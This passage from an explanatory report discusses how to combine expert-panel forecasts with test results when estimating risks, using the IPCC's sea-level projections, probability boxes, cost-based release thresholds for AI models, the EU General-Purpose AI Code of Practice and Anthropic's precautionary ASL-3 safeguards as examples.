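Bayes' rule requires a prior that doesn't already include the data. If the panel had known the trial's result and stated Beta(6.7, 80.3) as its view, an analyst who updated that view on the same result would get a mean of 6.5% and a 90% range from 4% to 10%. The mean moves only slightly, but the range is narrower than the evidence justifies because the trial is counted twice, as if 154 novices had taken part.

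The error can be much larger in a risk estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, capabilities such as passing the virology test raised the specialists' median risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, roughly a fivefold increase in the odds. An expert who already knows about those capabilities might state 1.5%. If the analyst then multiplies her odds by five because models have passed the test, the estimate becomes 7%.

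Weighting the experts can also cause double counting. Parry and colleagues identified their best forecasters by how well they had predicted the trial. An analyst who gave those forecasters more weight and then updated the weighted forecast on the trial's result would use that result twice, once to set the prior and once as data. To avoid this, the analyst can score the experts on one set of results and update on another.

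The best remedy is to elicit the estimates before the results come out. Active Site arranged this for its trial, and METR calls the recorded predictions a very useful reference point. The organisers should ask each expert which results she has already seen, including unpublished ones. Experts will always know about older tests, but this does no harm if the analyst updates only on newer ones.

When the results are already public, the organisers can ask for the weight of the evidence instead. Each expert states her current probability and the factor by which the result changed her odds. Dividing by that factor gives an estimate of her view without the result:

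odds without the result = stated odds ÷ factor

If an expert estimates the risk at 1.5% and says that the virology result multiplied her odds by five, her estimate without that result would be about 0.3%. The analyst can use 0.3% as her prior and apply one factor agreed for the whole panel, or compare the experts' factors to see whether they disagree about the test or about everything else.

These reconstructions are less reliable than answers given in advance, because people find it hard to set aside what they know. If the experts can't separate the test result from the rest of what they know, the analyst should treat their current estimate as already merged with that result and not adjust it further.

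## Reporting and deciding while the disagreement stands

An analyst who can't justify a particular weight for the panel or allowance for a trial's bias can report the two estimates separately, but someone still has to make a decision with them. Climate scientists have faced the same problem with sea-level rise, where an expert panel's upper values were much higher than those from most computer models of the ice sheets.

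### The ice-sheet panel and the models

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty in forecasts of sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 experts how much water the ice sheets would add to the oceans. The experts met in two workshops, in Washington and near London, and gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea.

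The organisers dropped two experts who had misread the questions and weighted the rest with Cooke's classical model. The cutoff with the best score would have given weight to only two experts, so the organisers chose a lower one, which kept eight and represented both workshops. They also asked how likely extreme outcomes were to occur together, and allowing for this raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

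If the world warms by 5 °C by 2100, the expert panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise is 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for very high emissions. The upper end of the expert panel's equivalent range was 94 cm, almost three times as high.

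In its 2021 report, the IPCC neither averaged the panel with the models nor left it out. These are its figures for total sea-level rise between 1995–2014 and 2100 with very high emissions:

| Source of the ice-sheet estimates | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Models of better-understood processes (medium confidence) | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.02 m |
| Expert panel | 1.01 m | 0.70–1.61 m |
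| Model that includes collapsing ice cliffs | 0.99 m | 0.82–1.19 m |
| Combined low-confidence range | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.61 m |

The IPCC calls only the medium-confidence range "likely", by which it means a probability of at least 66%. The same table gives the low-confidence range without that label. A city planning a sea wall can therefore see that the range from well-understood processes ends at 1.02 m, and that less certain processes could bring the total rise to 1.61 m or more.

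### Why the IPCC kept them apart

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, distinguish uncertainty that one probability distribution can express from ambiguity, where several distributions are reasonable and analysts can't agree how to weight them. Merging the distributions into one would hide the ambiguity, and so would leaving out the less certain evidence. The IPCC left rapid ice-sheet collapse out of the projection tables in its first three reports because it considered collapse improbable, although a scientist had warned of the danger in 1978.

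Kopp and colleagues argue that the two-range format will help policymakers. Two of them, Kopp and Oppenheimer, helped run the expert panel, so they are not neutral judges of how to present its results. But they identify a practical reason for putting both ranges in the main table. National and local authorities reduce the IPCC's projections to a few planning figures, and anything outside the main tables and charts is likely to be left out.

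Critics doubt that experts can put reliable probabilities on something nobody has observed. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that expert knowledge about sea level fits too many probability distributions to justify choosing one. This is a good objection to treating the panel's 5% chance of 178 cm as a precise figure, but a weaker one to publishing the panel's range under a low-confidence label, because relying on one model has a similar problem. van de Wal (2022) warns that taking every percentile from a single study suggests more confidence than current physics supports, and describes expert elicitation as an alternative.

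The sources also overlap. The panel included Rob DeConto, who led the work on the ice-cliff model, and Anders Levermann, who led one of the medium-confidence modelling studies. Bamber and colleagues think recent research on collapsing ice cliffs probably contributed to the panel's high values. The agreement between the panel's median of 1.01 m and the ice-cliff model's 0.99 m is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

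The IPCC also applied its format unevenly. Its main table gives a low-confidence range only for very high emissions, because it judged that the poorly understood processes matter little by 2100 if emissions are low. But in its more detailed figures for low emissions, the 83rd percentile is 0.61 m with the standard models and 0.80 m with the expert panel, a difference of 19 cm that may matter to a planner.

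Sea-level rise is an easier case than AI risk in one respect, because ice-sheet models and ice-sheet experts estimate the same quantity. An AI benchmark doesn't give a probability of harm, so an analyst has to put the result through a risk model, and experts usually supply some of that model's numbers. The "test-based" estimate then contains judgement too, and a report should identify whose judgement it is.

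The direction of the disagreement also differs between sea-level and AI estimates. A co-author of another expert survey, writing on the climate blog RealClimate (2021), points out that the extra uncertainty about sea level is all on the high side. In AI, panels have overestimated the results of uplift trials and underestimated benchmark results, so an analyst can't assume that the expert panel will always be more pessimistic than the tests.

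### Drawing bounds around both sources

The IPCC built its low-confidence range with a probability box, or p-box, which encloses several distributions without choosing between them. If F(x) is the probability that the true value is below x, the box's limits at each x are

lower limit = the smallest F(x) that any source gives

upper limit = the largest F(x) that any source gives

A range from the box runs from the lowest 5% quantile among the sources to the highest 95% quantile, though the analyst can use other pairs of quantiles. Every source puts at least 90% of its probability inside the 5%-to-95% range. So if any one source is right, the range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true value, even if the analyst doesn't know which source is right.

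The laboratory trial from the previous section shows how wide a box can be. The panel's forecast, counted as ten observations, gave a 90% range of 8% to 52% for the success rate of novices with AI. The trial alone gave 3% to 11%, so the box runs from 3% to 52%. The probability that more than 15% of such novices would succeed is 80% under the panel's distribution and 0.6% under the trial's, so the box shows only that it lies between those two figures.

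Bayes' rule is the better method for that success rate, but a box is more useful for the risk outside the laboratory, where the merged answer depends mostly on an assumed bias.

Adding a source can widen a box but never narrow it, so one careless extreme estimate can set the upper limit. The analyst should therefore write down a rule for which sources qualify before seeing their estimates. A box also doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, and it doesn't protect against every source being wrong. Kutej and Rass name p-boxes among the methods suited to severe uncertainty, but leave them out of their classification because it concentrates on methods common in everyday risk management. A regulator who receives a p-box may need help interpreting it.

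### When the disagreement changes the decision

Some disagreements don't matter for the decision. Suppose a test-based risk model puts the probability that criminals will use a certain AI model to cause a disaster next year at 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 0.5%. An expert panel says 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 5%. If both distributions follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, they compare with three possible limits as follows:

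| Highest acceptable risk | Chance that the risk is above the limit, by the test-based estimate | The same chance, by the panel's estimate | Decision if only central estimates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 24% | Both: release |
| 0.5% | 5% | 76% | Test-based: release; panel: hold back |
| 0.05% | 76% | 99.9% | Both: hold back |

If the limit is 2% or 0.05%, both sources lead to the same decision, so the people deciding don't need to settle which is right. They have to choose between the sources only if the limit is 0.5%.

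The result also depends on how sure they need to be. If the rule requires a 95% probability that the risk is below the limit, the test-based estimate still passes with a 2% limit, but the panel's doesn't, because it leaves a 24% chance that the risk is higher. A limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to the central estimate or to the upper end of the range. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds are mostly qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". It's impossible to tell whether 0.1% and 1% fall on the same side of a phrase like that.

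### The costs of the two errors

A limit can come from comparing what each mistake would cost. Suppose that holding the AI model back for a year costs $500 million in lost benefits, that a disaster would cost $100 billion, and that holding the model back would remove the risk. To keep the sums simple, take the two estimates as exact:

| | Expected cost if the risk is 0.1% | Expected cost if the risk is 1% |
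|---|---|---|
| Release | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Hold back | $500 million | $500 million |

The two choices cost the same when

risk = cost of holding back ÷ cost of the disaster = $500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%

Holding the model back unnecessarily would waste $400 million, and releasing it wrongly would cost an extra $500 million on average. Holding it back is therefore the better choice if the panel has more than a 44% chance of being right (400 ÷ (400 + 500)). Decision-makers don't need to agree on the exact probability, only on whether it is above 44%.

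The costs are often less balanced. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the limit falls to 0.05%, and both estimates support holding back. It also falls to 0.05% if an equally effective precaution, such as selling the model only to customers the company has checked, costs only $50 million. Finding a cheaper precaution can therefore settle a decision when more argument about the probabilities would not.

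The acceptable level of risk also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer loses revenue when a release is delayed but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so its own calculation would allow a higher risk than the public's. Before accepting a risk limit, a regulator should check whose losses were used to calculate it.

### What another test would be worth

A further test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the panel and the test-based estimate are equally likely to be right. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of $550 million, so holding it back for $500 million is slightly better. A perfect test would show which estimate was right. Half the time the company could release the model at an expected cost of $100 million, and half the time it would hold it back for $500 million, which averages $300 million. That is $200 million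 less than holding the model back without testing, so the test is worth up to $200 million.

Real tests make mistakes, so if a test identifies the right estimate 80% of the time, its value falls to $110 million. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing here, because the expected cost of release would be $505 million even after a reassuring result, so the company would still hold the model back. Under a fixed 2% limit on the central estimate, even a perfect test between these two estimates would be worthless, because the limit permits release under either one.

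Testing is cheap compared with such sums, even at the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost. Time is the bigger obstacle, because the company has to hold the model back or accept the risk while it waits for the result.

More research doesn't always narrow a panel's range. Bamber and colleagues found that experts had become less certain about the ice sheets in the six years since an earlier panel, probably because they had learned about processes that could speed up ice loss. A new AI test might similarly reveal a skill that nobody had considered, which would be useful even though it would widen the panel's range.

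### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on a website run by a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the text. For each serious risk, a developer who signs the Code has to take these steps:

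| Step | What the developer must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model-independent information | Gather evidence that doesn't come from testing the model | Expert panels are one of eight example methods, so a developer may choose others |
| Model evaluations | Test the model with methods that are at least "state of the art", including open-ended tests | Benchmarks and uplift studies are both only examples |
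| Risk modelling | Build on scenarios of how harm could happen | The choice of risk model |
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | A word such as "moderate" is enough; numbers are optional |
| Acceptance | Compare the risk with criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | The size of the margin |
| Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models | Justify why the risk is acceptable, and describe the evidence and assumptions | How to present evidence that conflicts |

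The Code's commitments on these steps don't rank expert judgement above or below test results, or give a rule for when they disagree. Developers must take into account all the information they have gathered, so they can't collect a panel's estimate and then ignore it. But a developer could meet this requirement by discussing a panel's estimate of 1% and explaining why it trusts the test-based estimate of 0.1% more.

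In practice, the acceptance criteria favour tests. For the risks the Code names, developers must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, while estimates of risk are optional. A model could therefore stay in a low tier because of its test scores even though a panel considered the harm fairly likely. The safety margin partly makes up for this, because it must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer could reasonably use a larger margin when its panel and its tests disagree, although the Code doesn't specifically require that.

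The Code's introduction refers to the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. According to the introduction, developers should therefore consider current trends in AI research and use when they identify risks, but the passage contains no instruction to act on the higher of two estimates.

The reporting rules are more demanding. The developer must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the risk, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. It must update the report if new developments seriously undermine the assessment, for example if a test turns out not to reflect the real world. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

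The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but that the Commission would start enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. From that date, it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Developers may also comply with the Act by means other than the Code. The AI Office can therefore question a developer about an unresolved disagreement, but it has no published formula for settling one. It may also lack the staff to question developers. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended enlarging the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to track the latest AI developments.

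### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A developer can also decide in advance to treat unresolved evidence as a reason for caution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks, although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that requires them. The safeguards strengthen security against theft of the model and include narrowly targeted measures against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

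Anthropic released the model despite the doubt, announcing it and the safeguards on the same day. Anthropic wrote the threshold, assessed the model and had a commercial interest in selling it, so the case is not an independent test of the approach. But it does show that a company can introduce safeguards before the evidence is settled and still release a model.

People who want a restriction normally have to show that the danger is real, but under a "cannot rule out" rule the developer has to show that it isn't. The argument for reversing the burden of proof is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic and the release irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Waiting for measured effects could then mean waiting until the disaster happens, and for rare events even ten years without an incident would provide almost no reassurance.

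There are also good reasons to wait. Panels overestimated how much AI would help laboratory novices and programmers, so acting on every alarming forecast would have meant reacting to effects that the trials didn't find. Restrictions can also harm people, such as security staff who lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. And once models saturate the available benchmarks, "cannot rule out" can become true of almost every strong model, so a rule based on it would no longer help anyone decide which ones need more protection.

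The case for taking precautions now rather than waiting seems stronger when the measures are cheap and easy to reverse than when they are expensive or permanent. Kopp and colleagues describe a similar approach to coastal planning, called adaptation pathways, in which planners start with measures they are unlikely to regret and decide in advance which observations would trigger the next step. An AI developer could initially limit access to vetted customers and widen it as monitoring and trials provide reassurance. The EU's Code lists this kind of staged access among its examples of safety measures. The developer should state at the start which results would lead it to lift the restriction, because otherwise a temporary precaution could last indefinitely without anyone having to defend it.

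### What a report should disclose

A report that leaves the estimates separate has to give readers enough information to understand the disagreement and check the decision. For the invented AI model above, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability that criminals use this model to cause a disaster costing at least $100 billion in the next 12 months |
| Panel's estimate | 1% (90% range 0.2–5%), from 12 experts with equal weights |
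| Test-based estimate | 0.1% (0.02–0.5%), from a private benchmark and a trial of 80 novices |
| Limits of the tests | The trial could reliably detect only a fourfold increase in success |
| Shared evidence | Nine experts had seen the benchmark result; two also supplied numbers for the test-based risk model |
| Bounds around both | 0.02–5% |
| Main cause of the disagreement | Whether the model's skills work against a defended network |
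| Limit | 0.5%, applied to central estimates |
| Decision under each estimate | Test-based: release; panel: hold back |
| Decision taken | Release to vetted customers only, because the extra cost is small |
| Next review | After a trial with security professionals, or in six months |

The report should also include each expert's answer, without names, because a panel whose members all say about 1% is different from one split between 0.01% and 10%. If the analyst has also calculated a merged estimate, the report should show it next to the two original estimates, along with the assumed strength of the forecast and the assumed bias of the trial.

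Under the Code, developers give the AI Office their full reports but publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A summary that reports the final decision but omits one of the two estimates would make the evidence look more settled than it is.

It also helps to record what each side expects from the next test. In this example, the panel might predict that 40% of security professionals would break into a defended network with the model's help, while the analyst behind the test-based estimate predicts 15%. If they write down these numbers before the test, the result will show whose view of the model's skills was closer, but not how many criminals will attack.
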